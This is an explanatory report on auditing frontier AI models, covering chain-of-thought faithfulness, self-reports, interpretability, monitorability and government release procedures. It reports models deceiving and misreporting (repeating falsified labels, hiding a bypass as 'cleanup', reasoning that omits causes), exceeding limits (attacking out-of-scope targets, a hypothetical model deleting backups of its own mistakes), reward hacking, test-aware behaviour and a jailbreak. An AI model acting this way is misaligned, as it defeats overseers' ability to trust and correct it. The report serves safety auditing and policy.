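A model that misbehaves because it thinks it is being tested could also misbehave in a real environment that it mistakes for a test. During UK AISI's hacking exercise, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges the target to be fake, the result is much less alarming. But UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds. UK AISI is running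 further experiments to find out how much this belief affects Astra's behaviour.

Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given the high rates of awareness and the three days Apollo had.

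## Using a model's explanations of its own behaviour as evidence

When tests can't settle whether a model is safe, an auditor may try to find out why it behaves as it does. Suppose Harrier deletes a folder of backups while repairing a customer's software. The log shows the same deletion whether Harrier did it because the disk was full or because the backups contained evidence of its own earlier mistake. Calder could solve the first problem with more storage and a rule about backups, but the second is much more serious.

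The auditor has three explanations for why Harrier deleted the folder. Before the deletion, Harrier wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts) that the disk was full and the backups were old. When the auditor asks the next day, Harrier replies that the customer had given permission. Calder's researchers, who recorded the model's internal activity, report that concepts related to mistakes and hiding were active just before the deletion.

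A faithful explanation states what actually caused the behaviour. Any of these three explanations might be faithful, but the auditor can't tell which by how reasonable each one sounds, because models are very good at writing explanations that sound reasonable.

### The chain of thought

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding good results, so the models learn to write whatever reasoning helps them get those results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this reasoning can be more revealing than the answer because, if nobody rewards it for looking good, it may contain an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Some models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in their training.

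A model might write down what an auditor wants to know for two reasons. The first is that some tasks are too hard to do without intermediate notes, much as most people need paper for long division. The usual design of language models limits how many steps a model can take internally before it produces the next word, so it has to work through a longer series partly in writing. The second is habit, since a model may still write out its reasons on easier tasks even though it doesn't have to.

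The chain of thought is therefore most informative about actions that take a lot of planning, such as a multi-stage break-in. Deleting a folder takes one command, so Harrier could have done it for a reason it never wrote down.

Even sensible reasoning may have little effect on what a model does next. OpenAI reports that in every run in a subset from UK AISI's hacking exercise, GPT-6 Astra considered what was in scope, but it still often went on to attack targets that were not. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking its limits seriously.

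### Reports the model gives when asked

A model answers questions about its own behaviour the way it answers any other question, by generating text that fits the conversation and its training. It may have some access to the internal processing that produced the behaviour, but it can also reread the conversation and make up a plausible reason.

A model's explanations of its own behaviour are easy to get, and the auditor can ask follow-up questions. But the model may repeat a falsehood. When Apollo Research questioned Astra about data labels that Astra had falsified, the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

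A model can also defend a choice it didn't make. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper Anthropic published in July 2026, researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then forced its reply to begin with the option it had not preferred. In 88% of cases, the model argued for that option. An auditor who read only the reply would have seen a fluent justification and no sign that the researchers had made the choice.

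*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models have any real access to their own internal states by putting a known state into the model. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as "dust", and added it to the model's activity while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

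That is better than guessing, but the result depended on the question. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. The model also added details that nobody could verify, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". Newer models have replaced Opus 4.1, so these rates are out of date. In one of the tests in Anthropic's July 2026 paper, a model reported injected concepts 54% of the time. The rate fell to 9% when the researchers disabled a small set of components that carry such concepts from one word to the next. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but the fall to 9% suggests that some self-reports depend on the state they describe.

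Lindsey's criteria are useful to an auditor even if the figures soon become outdated. A self-report must be accurate, and it must be one that would have been different if the state it describes had been different. The model also must not have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier output. Harrier's statement about permission fails the first criterion if the customer's messages contain no permission. If Harrier had instead repeated that the disk was full, it might only have been rereading its chain of thought, so the auditor could not count the repetition as separate evidence.

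Training may improve these reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models learned to report internal information more accurately, including OpenAI's late-2025 work on training models to be honest through "confessions". OpenAI now names confessions as one possible supplement to reading chains of thought. However, a model might learn to confess only to the kinds of misconduct its trainers already knew how to check. An auditor could test for this with planted faults that the developer has never seen.

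### Accounts from internal activity

The third kind of explanation comes from researchers rather than the model. A language model computes a long list of numbers at each layer as it processes text, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent.

Anthropic's July 2026 paper introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in that layer's numbers would affect what the model produces now or later, and average the effect over 1,000 passages of text. If *h* is the list of numbers at one layer and *J* is the average effect of that layer on the final layer, the lens turns *J* × *h* into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the layer's activity disposes the model to write, whether or not it writes them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these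 words to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and reason with.

The words in the lens can reveal things that the model's output does not. In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model wrote any word about deception. The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to exploit biases in its training rewards and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" kept appearing in the lens, even on unrelated questions such as simple sums, but neither word ever appeared for an ordinary version of the model.

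These results are impressive, but the researchers knew what was wrong with the second model before they looked. An auditor wouldn't know which words to watch for, and a word like "fake" can appear whether or not a model is being deceptive. It appeared in the lens when a model was inventing a bug, when a model suspected that a scenario was artificial, and when a model correctly recognised that somebody had given it fabricated search results.

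Other errors come from the tool. The lens produces single words with no grammar, so "customer", "deceive" and "avoid" could describe a plan to deceive the customer or a decision not to. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. They also warn that a well-practised bad habit might not show up in the lens, because models can do routine things without using the concepts it shows.

An advantage of this approach is that researchers can alter the activity and see what changes. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive, it did so in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the concepts associated with recognising a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This is much better evidence than a list of words because it shows that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. It was not the only cause, since the model still declined in most runs. Sonnet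 4.5 has since been superseded, so the result shows what the method can do rather than how current models behave.

### Testing an explanation by changing a suspected cause

The auditor can also add information that may influence the model's choice and check whether its explanation mentions it. Suppose the auditor gives Harrier 200 choices between two software libraries, first without advice and then with a note that Calder's chief engineer prefers library B. Harrier switches to B in 60 cases, and 24 of those 60 explanations (40%) mention the note. The other 36 cite speed and documentation.

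To interpret that figure, the auditor needs to run the same 200 cases once more without the note. Harrier might switch to B in 10 of them simply because its answers vary. About 10 of the 60 switches made with the note would then have had nothing to do with it, and Harrier would have been correct to leave it out of those explanations. If all 24 mentions came from the other 50 switches, Harrier would have mentioned the note in 48% of the switches that the note caused.

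The best-known use of this method is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting the hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. Both models are now outdated, but the test is still worth running because it showed that a model can use a cue constantly and hardly ever mention it.

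Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. These models date from early 2026 or before, but the range is so wide that an auditor can't apply one model's figure to another.

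How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its kind. They acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. Young cites an earlier study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor who planted only harmful hints would have overestimated how openly that model reports hints in general.

These scores depend on the scoring method. Young used three methods to judge whether a model had acknowledged a hint in the same 10,276 cases, and the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. If a law required 60% acknowledgement, the choice of method could easily determine which models passed.

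Mayne and colleagues also object that planted hints rely on a weakness that better models are losing. If Harrier ignored the chief engineer's note, it would have no changed answers to explain, and the auditor would learn nothing about its explanations. One alternative is to look for contradictions in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) does this without planting hints. A model might, for example, agree that library A is faster than B, then agree that B is faster than A, and argue for each answer in a different way. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Reasoning models did better than others in 2025, but their explanations were still not entirely faithful.

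### Testing an explanation by predicting new cases

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. To test this, the auditor shows a reader one of Harrier's decisions and asks them to predict what Harrier would do in slightly different cases, first without its explanation and then with it.

Suppose the reader predicts 70% of the new cases correctly without the explanation and 82% with it. The reader was wrong 30% of the time and is now wrong 18% of the time, so the explanation removed 12 of every 30 errors, or 40%. Mayne and colleagues call this the normalized simulatability gain:

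gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

With the figures above, the score is (0.82 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.40. A score of 1 means the reader predicts every case correctly after seeing the explanation, and 0 means the explanation didn't help. If the explanation had lowered accuracy from 70% to 64%, the score would be −0.20.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign, and five other AI models read their explanations. Every model's explanations helped on average, removing between 11% and 37% of the readers' errors. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with both human and AI readers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*,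 and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

A model's explanations of its own behaviour are useful, but they sometimes mislead. Between 5% and 15% of them led all five readers to predict the model's behaviour wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

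Explanations removed 42.8% of errors in a diabetes task but only 6.0% in moral dilemmas, so an auditor can infer little from a good score on medical cases about how a model explains a decision to break a rule.

The test is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different company's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the model's own explanations removed 35.9% of errors and the replacements removed 31.7%. In every family they tested this way, the replacements achieved roughly 90% of the benefit or more. The small remaining advantage suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But most of the benefit comes from having any sensible argument for the answer, which a model can write without introspection.

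The two tests can therefore give different results. Harrier might say that it prefers well-documented libraries. That explanation would correctly predict most of its choices but leave out the chief engineer's note. An auditor who wants to know whether an explanation is useful should run the prediction test, and one who suspects a particular hidden cause should plant it and check whether the model mentions it. Neither test covers a model that has a reason to mislead, and Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question how their results apply to such a model.

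### Monitorability and its decline in GPT-6 Astra

An auditor doesn't always need a complete explanation. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning and other visible signs. A chain of thought that leaves out half of the model's reasons is still useful if it reliably includes the dangerous ones. But even perfectly faithful reasoning doesn't help if nobody can follow it, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility to a human reader separately.

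OpenAI's researchers published monitorability tests in late 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the researchers change something in the task and ask the monitor whether the change affected the first model's answer. In others, they ask which method the model used on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a coding task. They then compare the monitor's answers with the truth.

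The score is the share of bad runs a monitor catches multiplied by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the good ones. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor.

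In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the monitorability of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", the model before it, and that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, much of the gap disappeared, except in two test settings. There, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale" in its reasoning. In some coding tasks, Astra described a way around the rules as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol had more openly described it as bypassing the restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate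 concealment, and an auditor shouldn't either.

An auditor needs to read both a model's reasoning and its answers, because either may mention something the other leaves out. Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from its actions and answers alone. On health questions with a patient's opinion planted in them, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning tended to leave it out. Young found the opposite pattern in his 12 models, which by one count acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and 28.6% of the time in their answers.

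Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning out. It has more control over the form of its reasoning, too. When OpenAI asked for reasoning in a particular form, such as all lowercase, Astra complied in 60.9% of reasoning chains of a certain length, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

Fortune (2026) reported that a new design lets Astra do part of its reasoning outside natural language, and that OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited how much it does so. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the new design did not cause the increase in control, and is still investigating what did.

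OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it received fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol in the simulated coding work. But a monitor produced those flags, and in OpenAI's separate tests Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when the monitor could see everything. Some of the drop in flags might therefore reflect misconduct that the monitor missed. Missed misconduct could explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misconduct less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely, since most of the flagged behaviour, such as deleting data without permission, is visible in the actions. An outside auditor should still check a sample of Astra's unflagged runs before accepting the comparison.

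A decline like this can undermine a safety case even if the model behaves no worse. Calder's case relied on a monitor that missed 3% of planted attacks. Suppose the next version of Harrier makes as many attempts but writes less, and the monitor misses 10% of them. Of 50 attempts a year, five would get past the monitor instead of 1.5. With the same sandbox, the yearly chance of a successful attack would rise from about 1.5% to about 5%.

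### How training can spoil the evidence

Suppose Harrier cheats on 10 of every 100 coding tasks and mentions it in its reasoning each time. Calder then starts to penalise reasoning that mentions cheating. Harrier can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If leaving out the mention is easier to learn, Harrier may still cheat on 10 tasks but mention it in only one. Calder would record a 90% fall in admitted cheating, and the auditor would no longer have a written admission for nine of the ten cases.

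The same thing can happen even if no one scores the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model help produce both its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning. If people who rate answers also see the reasoning, their ratings may reward reasoning that looks nice. Even a developer who reads the reasoning only to find and repair faulty training tasks may, over several models, come to favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

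Korbak and colleagues reasonably accept that correcting a model's reasoning might greatly improve its behaviour, and that a developer could justify a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in safety. But to make that case, Calder would need evidence of the gain other than the reasoning it had trained.

OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning. If that is right, avoiding direct pressure isn't enough to keep a model monitorable. To check the claim, an auditor would need the training records, which black-box access doesn't provide.

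Training can also shape a model's internal accounts. In another experiment in Anthropic's July 2026 paper, researchers trained a model to write about honesty whenever somebody interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" then became more common in the lens, even when nobody interrupted. The model did become more honest, with its dishonesty score in one test falling from 0.25 to 0.07. The score rose again to 0.22 when the researchers suppressed the new concepts. But an auditor could be sure of the improvement only because the researchers had measured the model's behaviour as well as the words in the lens.

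An audit could create the same problem. If Harrier had to produce clean-looking reasoning to pass, Calder would have a reason to train it to do so. An auditor should score how well the reasoning reveals planted faults and never how good it looks.

### Rules for admitting explanations

An auditor could apply these six rules to any of the three kinds of explanation.

1. Give more weight to an admission than to a denial or to silence. Korbak and colleagues warn that the absence of bad reasoning is not strong evidence of safety. Check admissions as well, because OpenAI's monitor wrongly suspected Sol in runs where it had tried a forbidden shortcut and then undone it.
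2. Treat every stated reason as a guess to test. If Harrier gives the full disk as its reason, run the task again with plenty of space.
3. Measure how reliable the explanations are for this version of the model, on this kind of task. Figures for an earlier version don't carry over, as Astra showed.
4. Don't count two explanations from the same model as independent. The second may be a retelling of the first.
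5. Obtain the original reasoning and the records of how the developer trained it. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare how often Astra recognised a test with the figure for an older model.
6. If the developer has trained the reasoning to look a certain way, give it little weight until it passes a fresh test with planted causes.

The evidence needed to back up an explanation depends on where it came from.

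| Explanation | What it may support | What must corroborate it | What it can never establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | That the model wrote down a plan or noticed a limit | The log of its actions, and a repeat with the suspected cause removed | That it had no other reason, or that it is safe |
| Report when asked | A list of things to check | Records from outside the conversation | What the model did, or why |
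| Account from internal activity | That a concept was probably active at a certain moment | A change in behaviour when researchers suppress the concept, and a comparison with a harmless model | An intention, or the absence of a danger |

The customer's messages contain no permission to delete the backups, so Harrier's report was false. The auditor then rebuilds the customer's system and runs the task 200 times with a full disk and 200 times with an empty one. Harrier deletes the folder in 12 of the full-disk runs and 11 of the empty-disk runs, so the full disk was not the main cause, even if Harrier gave it as the reason in its chain of thought.

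To test the remaining account, the researchers', the auditor removes the record of Harrier's mistake from the backups, keeps everything else the same and runs the task another 200 times. Harrier deletes the folder once. The record therefore seems to trigger most of the deletions, and the auditor can report that without relying on anything Harrier wrote. Calder has to fix the fault whatever the reason for the deletions, but it is harder to prove that Harrier meant to hide the mistake. Harrier might, for instance, have treated the folder as faulty output that needed clearing away.

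## Deciding whether the model may be released

Calder's auditor has found that a skilled hacker can get past Harrier's filter, that 400 employees can open a backup copy of its weights, and that Harrier tends to delete backups that record its own mistakes. Somebody has to decide whether Calder may release the model anyway. The answer depends partly on how quickly Calder can fix these faults and how much a delay would cost.

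### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | A finding that could lead to it | What Calder may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | No fault breaches the standard | Release the version the auditor tested |
| Clearance with conditions | Only skilled attackers can beat the filter | Sell Harrier to 200 vetted software firms, with the filter on |
| Delay for correction | The filter is missing from the business channel | Install it, let the auditor check it, then release |
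| Refusal | Harrier can run a major attack, and no known safeguard stops it | Keep Harrier off the market, and perhaps stop using it internally |
| Withdrawal after release | A stranger publishes a reliable way past the filter | Restrict Harrier or switch it off |

Clearance with conditions would probably be the most useful outcome, because many faults matter only for some customers or some uses, but somebody would have to check that Calder meets the conditions. A delay has to come with a list of what to correct, since otherwise Calder can't tell it from a refusal.

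Withdrawal works only while Calder runs Harrier on its own computers. If Calder had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies other people had downloaded, so models with public weights need a stricter check before release.

### Who would decide

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals in June 2026, and they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

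Under OpenAI's blueprint, the most capable models would need an evaluation by CAISI, the government's evaluator, before public release. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block its release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

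Khan (2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan concludes that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission is "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team tests a system by playing the attacker). Khan accepts that there is some value in not having a single government censor between a company and its customers. But the developer would face only bad publicity before a disaster and lawsuits after it, and neither would undo the disaster.

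Publicity is an especially weak safeguard here because the people who read the findings may not be the ones at risk. If Calder published CAISI's warning about its filter and released Harrier anyway, its customers would still have a good coding tool. The victims would be the owners of any networks an attacker used Harrier to break into.

Anthropic (2026) argues in its framework that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It offers legislators a set of options in which a government agency could act on any of four violations:

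- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The independent evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access. (Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra might qualify.)
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says this authority should go beyond current law and the proposals in Congress at the time.

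Khan describes Anthropic's plan as a testing regime, like the one for aircraft, in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail. The plan itself is more cautious. Under it, governments could start with a lighter approach, the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the ban applies to further models rather than the one that caused the problem. On a literal reading, a developer's first dangerous model could reach customers before the agency had any grounds to act. A law based on the framework would need to add a requirement that the evaluation be finished before launch.

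One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. But a lenient evaluator could also protect a dangerous model, unless the agency could show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time.

The standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed would have up to 30 days to review a model. Participation would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. A voluntary period would let reviewers practise before their mistakes could stop a product launch, though the companies most in need of review might be the last to join. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has also called for government review. A reviewer would not necessarily have the power to block a release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would review models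 but could not stop one from being released.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

While companies and legislators debated these powers, the government controlled two releases without a settled procedure. The first case began two days after Anthropic published its framework.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

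According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. The company later learned that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

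Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

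Anthropic objected that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial, and it supplied the evidence about the other models itself. But the government's letter contained no technical case to check that evidence against.

The order was also a poor match for the danger. A ban on foreigners would not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak, while the shutdown cut off millions of people who had no interest in it. Officials seem to have chosen the order because export controls were the legal tool they had. Requiring Anthropic to block the technique would have addressed the problem more directly, and a similar measure eventually ended the suspension.

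The US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the order still came three days after release. A system that requires approval before release would therefore need a procedure for reconsidering an approval, however good the first audit was.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

The second case involved a request, not an order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. According to DW, officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software.

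OpenAI agreed. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House approved the names. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. The company asked instead for a "repeatable process for future model releases" (Fortune, 2026).

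On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions, 12 days after the limited preview began. A White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, because release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

That may be legally correct, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government forced its main rival to switch off its best models. Few companies would have felt free to refuse. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order, since the government can deny having decided anything. OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal and no published test to pass.

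### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would replace such improvised interventions with a procedure, at least in the most urgent cases. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover only some users or uses, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. If the Secretary used this power against Harrier, the process would run as follows.

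1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. Calder first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent for that.
2. Calder has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner, unless the Secretary issues a final order.
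4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new written finding based on the facts at that point.
5. Calder can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The order remains in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Calder could also apply at any time for the order to end, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

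This is much better than the June letter, because each order would have to describe where the danger comes from and what would end the restriction. The weak point is the first 45 days, when no court could review a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. During that time the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, would hear Calder's objections to the Secretary's own order. The Fable 5 suspension lasted less than half that long.

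The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. A future government might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as a general concern about foreign intelligence services.

The bill does not make clear how dangerous a model must be before the Secretary can suspend it. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers any catastrophic risk that already exists, even if the catastrophe is unlikely to happen for years. The Secretary could then suspend almost any model with a serious weakness, including Harrier. A court might well reject that reading, since it makes the word "imminent" pointless. On the narrower reading, in which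 the catastrophe itself must be near, the Secretary would have no emergency power to act even if an assessor found Harrier's safeguards inadequate. Congress should settle this before it passes the bill, because the choice of reading determines whether the Secretary can block many releases or almost none.

### Two kinds of mistake

Whoever decides will sometimes release a dangerous model and sometimes hold back a safe one. Suppose 20 frontier models come up for review in a year, and two of them are unsafe. Suppose also that the audit catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

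On average, the audit catches 1.6 of the two unsafe models and misses 0.4. It also wrongly fails 1.8 of the 18 safe models and clears the other 16.2. The total cleared is 16.2 + 0.4 = 16.6, so the chance that a cleared model is unsafe is 0.4 ÷ 16.6, or about 2.4%, compared with 10% for a model that hasn't been audited.

That is a large improvement, but more than half of the 3.4 models that fail are safe. The regulator can change the balance by making the audit stricter or more lenient. The table compares the audit above with two invented alternatives.

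| Audit | Unsafe models caught | Safe models wrongly failed | Unsafe models released | Safe models delayed | Chance that a cleared model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.36 | 5.4% |
| Standard | 80% | 10% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.8% |

Moving from the lenient audit to the standard one stops 0.6 more unsafe models and delays 1.44 more safe ones, or 2.4 safe models delayed for each additional unsafe one stopped. Moving from the standard audit to the strict one raises that ratio to 12. If delaying a safe model costs $100 million, stopping one more unsafe model costs $240 million in the first move and $1.2 billion in the second.

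Whether $1.2 billion is too much depends on how much damage an unsafe model would cause. If one unsafe release in ten led to a disaster, the strict audit would be worth its extra cost only if the average disaster cost more than $12 billion. An attack on a power grid could easily cost that much, but most software failures would not. A regulator could therefore reasonably use the strict audit for the risks of biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and the standard one for lesser risks.

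Nobody knows the real error rates, which weakens this calculation. In UK AISI's game, the auditors at first flagged harmless models far more often than even the strict audit here would. An audit no better than a coin toss would hold back nine safe models and one unsafe one, and 10% of the cleared models would still be unsafe, the same share as before the audit. A regulator should test its auditors on models with known faults before letting their verdicts stop a release.

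Conditions can also reduce the harm from mistakes. If the auditor is unsure about Harrier, Calder could release it to vetted customers while testing continues. Calder would then lose only some sales if the model is safe, and fewer people would have access to it if it is unsafe.

### What happens when the auditor is late

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a model can be released if CAISI misses its deadline. Suppose CAISI uses the standard audit but misses the deadline for a random five of the 20 models. Those five include 0.5 unsafe models on average, and all of them are released. The other 15 include 1.5 unsafe models on average, of which the audit fails to detect 0.3. The average number of unsafe models released doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, even if developers always follow CAISI's advice. The result could be worse if developers with doubtful models learned to submit them when CAISI was busiest.

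Under the opposite rule, that no model is released until its audit is finished, an understaffed agency would hold back safe models for months, and a hostile one could refuse a model without ever giving a reason. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems the best compromise, provided the agency has to explain the extension and can't keep renewing it.

The review period should also start only when the developer has supplied everything the auditor needs. Otherwise Calder could hand over the test logs on day 29 of a 30-day review.

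### Appeals

Developers need a way to challenge a wrong decision, since more than half of the failures in the standard audit are mistakes. One of Anthropic's options would require the agency to go to court before imposing a remedy, but would let it act provisionally if a catastrophe were imminent. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first, and Calder can sue afterwards. Acting first makes sense when people could die within a week, but for slower dangers a judge should probably see the evidence before a company loses a product.

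An appeal should examine what was wrong with the first audit, not just give the model another chance to pass. Suppose every model that fails the standard audit gets a second one with the same error rates, and a pass in either is enough. The number of safe models delayed falls from 1.8 to 0.18, but the number of unsafe models released rises from 0.4 to 0.72 because each has two chances to pass. With a third chance, almost one unsafe model would be released, or nearly half of the total.

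So Calder should have to point to an error, such as a test of the wrong version or a miscounted result. It could also fix the fault and ask for a new audit of the corrected model. The auditor should keep the failed results, repeat the tests that Harrier failed, and add some new ones in case Calder trained it only on the old ones.

### Re-audits and incident reports

A clearance applies only to the model and safeguards the auditor examined. If Calder updates Harrier every week and each update needs a 30-day review, four more updates will be waiting when the first review ends. Calder might then put off even updates that would make Harrier safer.

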